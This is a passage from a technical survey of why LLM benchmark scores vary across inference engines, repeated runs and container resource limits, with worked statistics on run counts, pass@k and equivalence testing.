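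One or two engines account for most of each of the two largest gaps. Without Ollama, the gap for Llama on GSM8K shrinks from 10.24 points to 0.68. Without Ollama and LMDeploy, the gap for DeepSeek shrinks from 16.60 to 0.23. Changing the GPU had much less effect. When the team reran GSM8K for these two models on an L40, each engine's score changed by less than 1 point, while the gaps between engines were 11.45 and 17.21 points. The gaps also persisted at temperature 0.7. With batches of four, DeepSeek's gap was 4.55 points, but that test didn't include Ollama or llama.cpp.

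### Extra tokens and unrequested penalties

Much of the gap came from engines that changed the prompt or the decoding rule without the user's request. Ollama added a start-of-text token to the prompt, even in its "raw" mode. The templates for Llama and DeepSeek already supply that token, so it appeared twice in their prompts. Removing the extra token raised Llama's GSM8K score by 8.34 points and DeepSeek's by 7.35. LMDeploy also added the token for DeepSeek, and removing it raised the score by 4.70 points to 78.24%, exactly the score from SGLang and llama.cpp. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use a start token.

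Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. Engines typically divide a repeated token's $z$ value by the penalty when $z$ is positive. A $z$ of 22 then falls to 20, which cuts the token's odds against any unpenalized token by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. A worked math solution has to repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty can easily cause mistakes. Turning it off raised DeepSeek's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67.

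For Llama, the two corrections add up to almost exactly the difference from transformers (74.30 + 8.34 + 1.67 = 84.31, against 84.23). For DeepSeek, they add up to more than the difference, so the two effects must overlap. Pape's team removed each default separately and didn't report a combined test on either model. This is still the paper's most useful result for anyone trying to reproduce a score, because both defaults are easy to change once you know about them.

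### Small shifts in both directions

Other causes are harder to remove because they help make the engines fast. One is prefix caching, which lets an engine reuse stored computations from the start of an earlier prompt. Turning it off raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. Turning off CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of GPU operations that the chip can replay quickly, also had mixed effects. It raised Llama's GPQA score by 1.52 points in SGLang and lowered DeepSeek's by 1.52 in vLLM.

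The engines also break exact ties differently. When two tokens have identical $z$ values in FP16, transformers picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's choice depends on the timing of parallel threads. Patching LMDeploy to follow the transformers rule lowered DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points but barely affected GSM8K. Pape's team also compared the engines' internal values layer by layer and found that small differences built up gradually until the top token changed, with no single layer responsible.

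Each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is worth 0.51 points, so a shift of 3.54 points is seven questions. That isn't many if a change of setting affects a lot of answers. If 40 answers switch between right and wrong, each equally likely to go either way, the net change will typically be around $\sqrt{40}$, or six questions, which is 3 points. Shifts like these therefore don't show that caching or a tie-breaking rule makes a model better or worse. The shifts also have no consistent direction, which suggests that most of them are due to chance.

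Two engines can disagree on many questions while the average scores barely change, because gains and losses cancel out. Answers that change from one wrong option to another don't affect the score. DeepSeek gave different final answers under Ollama and transformers on about 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, but its scores differed by only 219 questions, or 16.6 points. If evaluators publish the result for each question, others can see these changes and run a paired comparison, which is a much more sensitive test than comparing two averages.

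### Whether the rankings survive

These results are somewhat reassuring for someone who only wants to know which model is best. Of the 20 rankings from five engines on four benchmarks, 19 put the models in the same order as transformers did. But most of the models had widely different scores. On GPQA in transformers, Llama scored 24.75% and Qwen3 Thinking 30B scored 71.72%, a gap far larger than any engine effect in the study.

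The one exception involved two closely matched models. In transformers, Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek on GPQA, 35.86% to 33.33%. In LMDeploy, DeepSeek led 35.86% to 35.35%, a difference of one question. This benchmark can't separate the two models, whichever engine runs them, so the reversal isn't evidence that LMDeploy favors DeepSeek. Many leaderboard positions depend on gaps of this size or smaller.

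A developer could also exploit the differences by running a benchmark on several engines and publishing the highest score. Qwen3 4B scored 34.81% on GPQA in vLLM and 38.89% in llama.cpp, a difference of about 4 points. Pape's team found no engine that scored best in every case and no evidence that anyone had chosen one to inflate a score. They recommend choosing the engine before running the benchmark. Safety results need the same care, because the success rate of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) against DeepSeek varied by 8.9 points between engines.

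It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest commercial models. Yuan's models had at most 8 billion parameters and Pape's at most 30 billion, and both teams ran the models themselves. Fu's finding that size made little difference to the probabilities is mildly reassuring, but it covers only models up to 12 billion parameters. The Pape study may understate the variation due to arithmetic because it ran one request at a time, which removes the batch effects of a busy server, and used FP16, which rounds more finely than the BF16 that many evaluators use. Its figures for hidden defaults apply to particular versions, such as Ollama 0.13.5, and an update could remove those defaults or introduce others. Outsiders testing a company's hosted model usually can't see the engine or its settings.

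### Default settings and very small models

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on smaller models in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*. They tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. They used vLLM, Ollama and transformers, which they called directly, through its own "pipeline" wrapper and through LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications.

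Under greedy decoding, the pipeline wrapper matched the direct calls exactly. LangChain ran the same copy of Llama 3.2 1B but handled the prompt differently, which changed the model's scores by an average of 4.9 points. vLLM stayed within 0.1 points of transformers on average for Llama and Gemma, but was 2.5 points away for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

Masoudian and colleagues attribute the Qwen difference to vLLM's kernels, but a difference in the default repetition penalty seems a more likely cause. They list Qwen's default as 1.1 in transformers and 1.0 in vLLM, while Llama and Gemma use 1.0 in both. The greedy test fixed the temperature, seed and answer length, but the paper doesn't mention fixing the penalty. In a second test, they set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere and turned sampling on, and Qwen's average difference on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 points to 0.7. That average covers all the frameworks,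 so the drop doesn't prove that the penalty was responsible, but it's what one would expect if it were.

The paper's headline estimate is that the choice of framework itself accounts for about 39% of the variance under default settings. This is the variance between frameworks under greedy decoding (0.00074) divided by the variance when each uses its own defaults (0.00190). The other 61% comes from sampling and the defaults. The defaults include a maximum answer length of 16 tokens in vLLM, 20 in transformers and no limit in Ollama, so an evaluator who changes nothing is partly comparing complete answers with truncated ones. If the repetition penalty was also active in the greedy test, the 39% is too high.

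Reports need to give the engine's settings as well as its name, because settings can also affect scores. *Attention to Detail* (2026) compared three configurations of vLLM and found that changing the attention kernel and prefix caching could change accuracy as much as switching to a model of a different size. It used random sampling with 30 repetitions, so chance may explain part of the difference.

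### Tool calls that never reach the model

When a benchmark tests agents, the engine can also affect the score through how it handles tool calls. A harness usually sends the list of available tools in a separate field of its request. The engine writes that list into the prompt, then converts the model's reply into a structured command that the harness can carry out. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, set out to measure how often small models produce valid tool calls and found that the rate depended heavily on the engine.

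Ollama rejected every tool request for Phi-3 and Gemma 3 before running the model, because its settings listed those models as not supporting tools. llama.cpp accepted the same request with the same weights. For the two models tested on vLLM and SGLang, vLLM refused the request unless the tester had started it with extra options. SGLang accepted the request but returned any tool call as ordinary text.

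When Ollama rejected a request, the test harness retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as the model's response. Counting valid tool calls in the saved record would give Phi-3 a score of 0%, although the task never reached Phi-3. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, Phi-3 averaged 38%. Better logging would prevent the false zero, but Ollama would still reject the request.

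The best way of offering tools also varied by model. Adding a written list of tools to the normal request raised Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's rate of valid calls from 23% to 82%, and Llama 3.2's from 60% to 82%. Dropping the separate structured tools field and keeping only the written list made little further difference to Qwen, but Llama's rate fell to 44% because it had been trained to use the structured format. Giving every model an identical interface may therefore still favor some of them.

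Even with the engine and interface fixed, the method of averaging could change the result greatly. In the text-only test, the smallest Qwen model made valid calls in 85% of all its turns, but when the rate was averaged across its eight attempts at the task, it was only 34%. Seven attempts failed within a turn or two, while the eighth repeated valid calls for 41 turns and so accounted for most of the turns. The 95% interval around the 34% runs from 9% to 59%, so these tests can't rank the weaker models. Tang and Zheng say this too, and add that an earlier pilot with three attempts had shown a clean trend with model size that disappeared when they ran eight.

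Forcing the models to write valid calls didn't solve the problem either. With output restricted to the correct format, all nine local models made a valid call in all eight single-step trials. But the same restriction left the weaker models unable to stop in a full task, and one went on for 869 turns before the researchers cut it off.

When a model scores 0% on tool use, Tang and Zheng advise checking first whether the server refused the request, then whether it was set up to recognize the model's tool calls, and only then attributing the score to the model. Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the capability claim. The server's refusal does not measure the model's own ability, but a customer who installs that model with that inference engine will get an agent that can't use tools.

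## Experiments that repeat the same test

An evaluator can fix the hardware, the engine, the harness and the prompt and still get a different score on the next run. For agents, two such runs often differ by a point or two, about as much as many announced improvements. Repeating the test shows how large this variation is, which lets an evaluator work out how many runs a comparison needs and how close a second score must be to count as reproducing the first.

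### Chance within a run and chance in the choice of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ tasks, and an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on any one attempt. Each result is like the toss of a weighted coin, which has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the tosses are independent, the fraction of tasks solved in one run has variance

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

A task adds nothing to this sum if the agent always or never solves it, and adds the most, 0.25, if the agent has an even chance of solving it. On a 100-task benchmark, an agent that always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the rest scores 50% every time. An agent with an even chance on every task also averages 50%, but its score has a standard deviation of 5 points. If a server fault hits many tasks in the same run, their outcomes are no longer independent, and the score can vary more than the formula predicts.

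Averaging $K$ runs divides this variance by $K$. That is the whole story if the claim concerns only these $N$ tasks. Often the tasks stand for a wider population, such as all bug reports of a similar kind, and a different selection would have been easier or harder. The variance of the average score is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V+\frac{W}{K}\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the success chances from task to task and $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. More runs reduce only the part with $W$, while more tasks reduce both parts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $V$ is 1/12 and $W$ is 1/6. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but even an unlimited number can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

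*New Report*, which summarizes guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The most common error bar, the standard deviation of the question results divided by $\sqrt{N}$, suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The 3-point standard error on GPQA Diamond in the first section is an error bar of this kind. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on similar questions.

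The balance between $V$ and $W$ depends on the benchmark. NIST compared two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, on which models averaged about 83%. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results for word problems about tables than for formal logic, but results varied more from one table problem to another. Extra runs would therefore steady the logic score more than the table score.

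### Ten runs of the same agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It used three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with further training on coding) and the 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each combination ran ten times at the developer's suggested temperature and ten times at temperature 0, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table shows the mean score and the standard deviation between runs.

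| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

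The paper's headline figures are the gaps between the best and worst of ten runs, which ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap grows as an evaluator adds runs, so the standard deviation, which doesn't, is a better figure to apply to other experiments. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, two runs of the same agent differ by 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty.

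Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six rows, because rounding and batch effects still change tokens. The table is only weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less steady, because ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 are compatible with a true value from 1.0 to 2.7.

Temperature 0 changed what the experiment measured. DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature just to steady a score, and had shown why doing so may not help even in theory. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions in one token, with success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. $W$ falls to zero, but $V$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single run estimates generalized accuracy no more precisely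 than before. More runs also no longer improve the estimate.

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) gave the opposite advice in an earlier paper, *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*. They recommended temperature 0 with a fixed seed unless the evaluator has a reason to test other settings. With those settings, they rarely needed more than three repeats to get a prediction interval no more than 1 point wide. A prediction interval is the range in which the average of an equal number of new runs should fall. But they tested models of the GPT-4o generation on questions about compass directions and told them to reply with only the answer, whereas agents in the SWE-bench experiment made about 31 tool calls per attempt. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, three repeats give a prediction interval more than 10 points wide, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 70 repeats.

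### Early differences and opposite outcomes

Two attempts at the same task usually diverge almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd, respectively. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the first difference fell within the first 1% of the attempt.

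In one example, the agent is asked to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Some early differences matter less, since most tasks can be solved in several ways.

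Scores on longer tasks in business software can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks across 23 web applications for work such as accounting and customer records. Most tasks take more than 100 steps. Agents earn partial credit for each checkpoint they pass, and the software returns to the same starting state before every attempt. On a task about a personnel complaint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three attempts. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

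Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it occurs. More broadly, across the four models with repeated attempts, taking the best of three attempts instead of a single one raised the average score by roughly 8 points. Swings on single tasks mostly average out over a benchmark. If the score on one of 106 tasks moves by 0.679, the total moves by 0.64 points. But the top three models scored 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2%, so one such swing is enough to change their order.

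### Best case and worst case

Repeated runs also let an evaluator calculate pass@k and pass^k. Both are averages over all the tasks. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, that task contributes

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\ \text{ to pass@}k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\ \text{ to pass}^{\wedge}k$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $m$ attempts. The fraction in the first formula is the share of those picks that contain only failures, and the fraction in the second is the share that contain only successes. A task solved in 2 of 10 attempts scores 0.20 on pass@1, 0.78 on pass@5 and 0 on pass^5.

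DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. In five attempts at each task, it would therefore fail every time on about 47% of tasks and have mixed results on about 37%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. For the same reason, calculating pass^3 as 0.75³, as in the first section, is right for a single task but not for a benchmark whose tasks vary in difficulty.

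Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 was 24.9 points, which the paper's introduction wrongly gives as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That gap, from pass^5 to pass@5, is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview alone.

A high pass@k is useful to a customer only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The benchmark has hidden tests to check this, but a company with a new bug usually has no such tests.

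### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agent A really beats agent B. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$. If both agents have a between-run standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs needed for each is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

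The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With $\sigma=1.5$ points and $\Delta=2$ points, this gives $2\times 7.85\times 2.25/4=8.8$, or nine runs of each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The formula treats $\sigma$ as known, so an evaluator who has to estimate it from the same runs needs about ten instead of nine to detect a 2-point difference.

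If each agent is run only once, the chance of detecting a true 2-point difference is about 16%. The worse agent would score higher about 17% of the time.

The same comparison takes more runs on a smaller benchmark. With 100 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, the standard deviation rises to 3.4 points and the evaluator needs 45 runs of each agent, though the total is still 4,500 attempts per agent.

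In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task. An agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They paired three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing (0.0107). When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs each, the weaker harness scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of those runs.

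The experiment could still detect a real difference. Replacing one model with a larger one from the same family raised the average by 0.0091, which is seven standard errors. If each model had been run only once, however, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. The authors estimate that distinguishing the harnesses they observed would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model. They advise choosing the number of runs based on the smallest difference that would change a decision, rather than on a gap found in the data, which may be large by luck.

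### What pairing can and cannot remove

A paired comparison looks at two agents' results task by task. It can need fewer runs because some tasks are hard for every agent. If a benchmark happens to contain many such tasks, both scores fall, and the difference between them hardly changes.

Pairing helps when the claim is about a wider population of tasks. It doesn't help with the nine-run calculation, which concerns a fixed set of tasks, because the standard deviation there contains only luck within runs, and A's luck is independent of B's. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the table implies that $V$ and $W$ were both about 0.11. If two agents had those values and, hypothetically, their success chances had a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, detecting a 7-point difference on 500 tasks with 80% power would take three runs of each agent without pairing and one run of each with it. Detecting a 5-point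 difference would take two runs of each with pairing. Without pairing, no number of runs would be enough, because repetition doesn't reduce $V$.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in a paired comparison, where two models are compared question by question, random variation between runs of the same model typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging a few runs therefore helps more in a paired comparison than in an unpaired one.

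### When a second score reproduces the first

Outsiders who rerun a benchmark often report that their score is "not significantly different" from the published one. This is weak evidence that they reproduced the result, because the noisier the scores are, the further apart they can be without differing significantly. With one run each and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, only a difference above 4.2 points is significant, so 71% and 67% would count as agreement.

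An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator sets a margin before running anything, say 2 points, and starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. One test tries to rule out a difference of +2 or more and another tries to rule out −2 or less. The scores count as equivalent only if both succeed, which at the 5% level is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin. In these hypothetical cases, the standard deviation is again 1.5 points:

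| Runs by each side | Difference in averages | 90% interval | Result with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | −4.0 to 4.8 | Undecided |
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | Reproduced |
| 40 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Reproduced, although the difference is significant |

A difference between scores can be detectable and still fall within the margin for equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, set that margin at 10 points between the two languages. Four models showed a detectable difference, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, so the scores still counted as equivalent. The test can't be used to decide whether 10 points is a sensible margin, because that depends on how the scores will be used.

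Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the number of runs. They developed it for comparing training methods, but the arithmetic is the same for benchmark runs:

$$n\ge\frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma=1.5$ and a margin $\delta$ of 2 points, each side needs about 10 runs for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true averages are equal. A 1-point margin requires about 39 runs per side. An earlier study by Knopov, done without such planning, compared two training methods using two runs of each. The results were close, but the study had only about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence at its chosen margin. It needed 12 runs per method.

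These formulas imply a limit on what an outsider can do with a score from a single run. The published score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which outside runs cannot reduce. Even after a thousand of them, the 90% interval extends about 2.5 points on either side of the observed difference, so it can never fit within a 2-point margin. The outsider can instead use a prediction interval, as Blackwell and colleagues proposed. After ten outside runs, a single published score from the same setup should lie within about 3.6 points of their average. A score outside that range suggests that something differs, though a score inside it doesn't prove that the setups are the same.

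Companies that compress a model to make it cheaper to run often claim that it performs like the original without testing for equivalence. Singh (2026) examined 16 claims of equivalence in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. None had a numerical margin set in advance. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim, so nobody could run a paired test afterward. In 145 of the 1,707 public comparisons Singh collected, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

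Singh estimates that a paired test with a 2-point margin typically needs 1,855 questions, about a quarter of the 7,722 that an unpaired test would need. Both numbers are too low for the stated power of 80%. Singh uses a z-value of 0.84, which gives only 60% power when the two models are truly equal, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. With the value of 1.282 that Knopov and Shvai use, the paired test needs about 2,570 questions, still about a quarter of the unpaired number.

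### Newer agents

The models in the SWE-bench experiment were much weaker than the best of 2026, and stronger agents might score more consistently. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on the other six in none. Its average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

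The variance formula gives a standard deviation of only 1.1 points for two tasks with an 80% chance of passing and 48 whose results never vary. The reported 1.8 points is what results if both failures fell in the same run, leaving four identical scores and one that was 4 points lower. With so few unstable tasks, a single bad run largely determines the standard deviation.

That agent was steady because most of the tasks were either easy or impossible for it. Harder benchmarks still show considerable variation:

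- In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, eight agents had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds. The leader, Hy4-Preview, scored between 32.7% and 40.2%. It still came first in every round, and the only changes in rank were among closely matched agents lower down.
- *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on a series of changes to web applications, ran the Anthropic and GPT-5.6 models three times but the open models only once. It warns that gaps of about 0.01 in its grade, such as the one between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, don't establish a ranking.

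Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times on GAIA, a general assistant benchmark, and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They measured how consistently a model succeeds or fails by averaging $(2p_i-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p_i$ is the model's success rate on task $i$. This average equals $1-4W$, where $W$ is the run-to-run part of the variance. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks.

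Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. It may also be partly because a model gets a perfect consistency score on any task it always fails. As models improve, they begin to succeed occasionally on some of these tasks, which raises $W$ before further improvement lowers it.

### Whether repetition costs too much

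The usual objection to repeating runs is the price, which Bjarnason and colleagues accept is a real concern for academic groups like theirs. Their 80 runs of the two smaller models took about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 44 per run. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, running two such agents nine times each would cost about $1,600. A company announcing a product can afford that, though running a frontier model on long tasks can cost far more.

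The choice of harness can affect the cost of an evaluation more than the number of runs does. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that a run on one model cost $0.08 at list prices in the pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the host reused far more of pi's earlier input. An evaluator could make 23 runs in pi for the price of one in Claude Code, but those runs would measure a different agent.

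Some claims need fewer than nine runs. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of each agent are enough to detect a 5-point difference, and one is enough for 10 points. Claims about small improvements need the most runs, and a developer who can't do that many can leave the claim out.

Evaluators can also concentrate repeat runs on the tasks whose results vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. Fifteen passed every time and one failed every time, so all the variation in task completion came from the other 16. Rerunning only the failures gives the agent second chances and pushes the score toward pass@k. A fairer method is to use a few trial runs to find the unstable tasks, then estimate the success rate on those tasks from fresh runs and give every task equal weight in the final average.

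If the claim is about a wider population of tasks and new tasks are available, the best use of a fixed number of attempts is to try as many tasks as possible once each. One attempt at each of a thousand tasks gives a mean score with variance $(V+W)/1000$, where $V$ is the variance between tasks and $W$ is the variance between attempts at the same task. Ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks give $(10V+W)/1000$. Repetition is better only when the benchmark has no more tasks or when the claim is about those particular tasks.

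A developer who runs the benchmark only once can still report the usual standard error for free, since it requires only the score and the number of tasks. For a SWE-bench Verified score of 34.4%, it is 2.1 points, compared with the 1.5 found across ten runs, so it errs on the cautious side for benchmark accuracy. Publishing the result for each task also costs almost nothing, and it spares later testers from paying to run the first agent again.

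## Agent benchmarks whose resources, tasks or dependencies change

A task for a coding agent includes a working computer as well as text, unlike a question in GPQA Diamond, which is the same text for every model. The agent's success can depend on the computer's memory, the time limit and what the agent can download. These conditions differ between evaluators and change over time, so two scores on the same benchmark can differ by more than chance variation between runs.

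Terminal-Bench is the best-documented case. Its tasks are command-line jobs, such as compiling old software, repairing a code repository or training a small text classifier. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) reports that users found several problems in the first version. One task involved downloading a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its bot defenses, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. Merrill and Shaw's team checked the new version's tasks by hand and with language models before release.

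*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into five parts: the instruction the agent sees, the environment it works in, which is a container, a reference solution known to be correct, the test code that grades the agent's work, and a budget of processor cores, memory and time. Changing the instruction, environment, tests or budget can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

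### Six memory and processor settings

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, traces the mismatch to how each system enforced the benchmark's resource limits.

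Container software has separate settings for the amount of memory it reserves for a container and the amount at which it kills the container. Suppose a task specifies 2 GB, and the agent starts a program that mostly uses 1.5 GB but briefly needs 2.3 GB. If both settings are 2 GB, the software kills the container and the attempt fails, but if the upper limit is 6 GB, the program finishes. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount, while the leaderboard's hosting provider allowed temporary overuse.

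Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reported figures for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| The specified amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to 3 times the specified amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher |
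| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to about three times the specification mainly prevented spurious crashes. Many of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, so the success rate rose by less than the error rate fell. Beyond that point, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents being able to use approaches that don't fit in a small container, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

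One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard Python data-science libraries. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's built-in library, and succeed under either limit. A tight limit therefore tests whether agents can work economically, while a loose one also lets agents that rely on heavy tools succeed, and both are reasonable things to test.

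Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate upper limit for each task, far enough apart to prevent spurious crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels are "within noise of each other". For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests an upper limit of three times the specification, because success rates did not differ significantly between that limit and strict enforcement (p = 0.40). The limit is sensible, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that it leaves scores unchanged, which would require an equivalence test. If the difference was 1.9 points, a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.3 points and a 90% interval from roughly −2 to +6. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect larger than many gaps between leading models.

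The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory. Scores rose steadily with memory, but by only 1.54 points in total. Anthropic reports no significance test. If results varied between attempts about as much as DeepSWE-preview's did, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive.

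Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in several of its own models but varied in size. It says the trends seem to hold for other companies' models, though it has not tested this rigorously. If extra memory raised every agent's score by 6 points, the rankings of different companies' models would stay the same as long as all evaluators used the same settings. The Bayesian network task suggests that some models would gain more than others, which could change the rankings even with identical settings, but nobody has measured by how much. Until developers publish and match their settings, Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points.

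### Tasks that broke after release

Merrill and Shaw's checks missed some defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks and found defects in 28. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had already identified 11 of these in its own audit.

In 16 tasks, the instruction didn't match the tests. The release notes from Terminal-Bench (2026) describe a database task whose instruction specified PostgreSQL while the tests checked for Spark SQL output. Eight tasks had problems with their environment or resources, such as a memory limit too low for a valid solution. Twelve had task drift, meaning that a change in a package, website or other outside resource had altered the task since release. Some tasks had two kinds of defect, so the numbers add up to more than 28. The May release notes listed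 only nine drift tasks, and the November paper doesn't explain the difference.

Drift occurred even though the maintainers had pinned the containers by distributing prebuilt copies with fixed contents. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a version of the benchmark packaged for another testing framework, uses these copies by default but also lets evaluators rebuild them from the recipes. A rebuild can pick up newer packages if the recipe doesn't fix every version. Even the prebuilt copies had internet access, so a solution that downloaded a package or read a web page could receive something different in March than in November.

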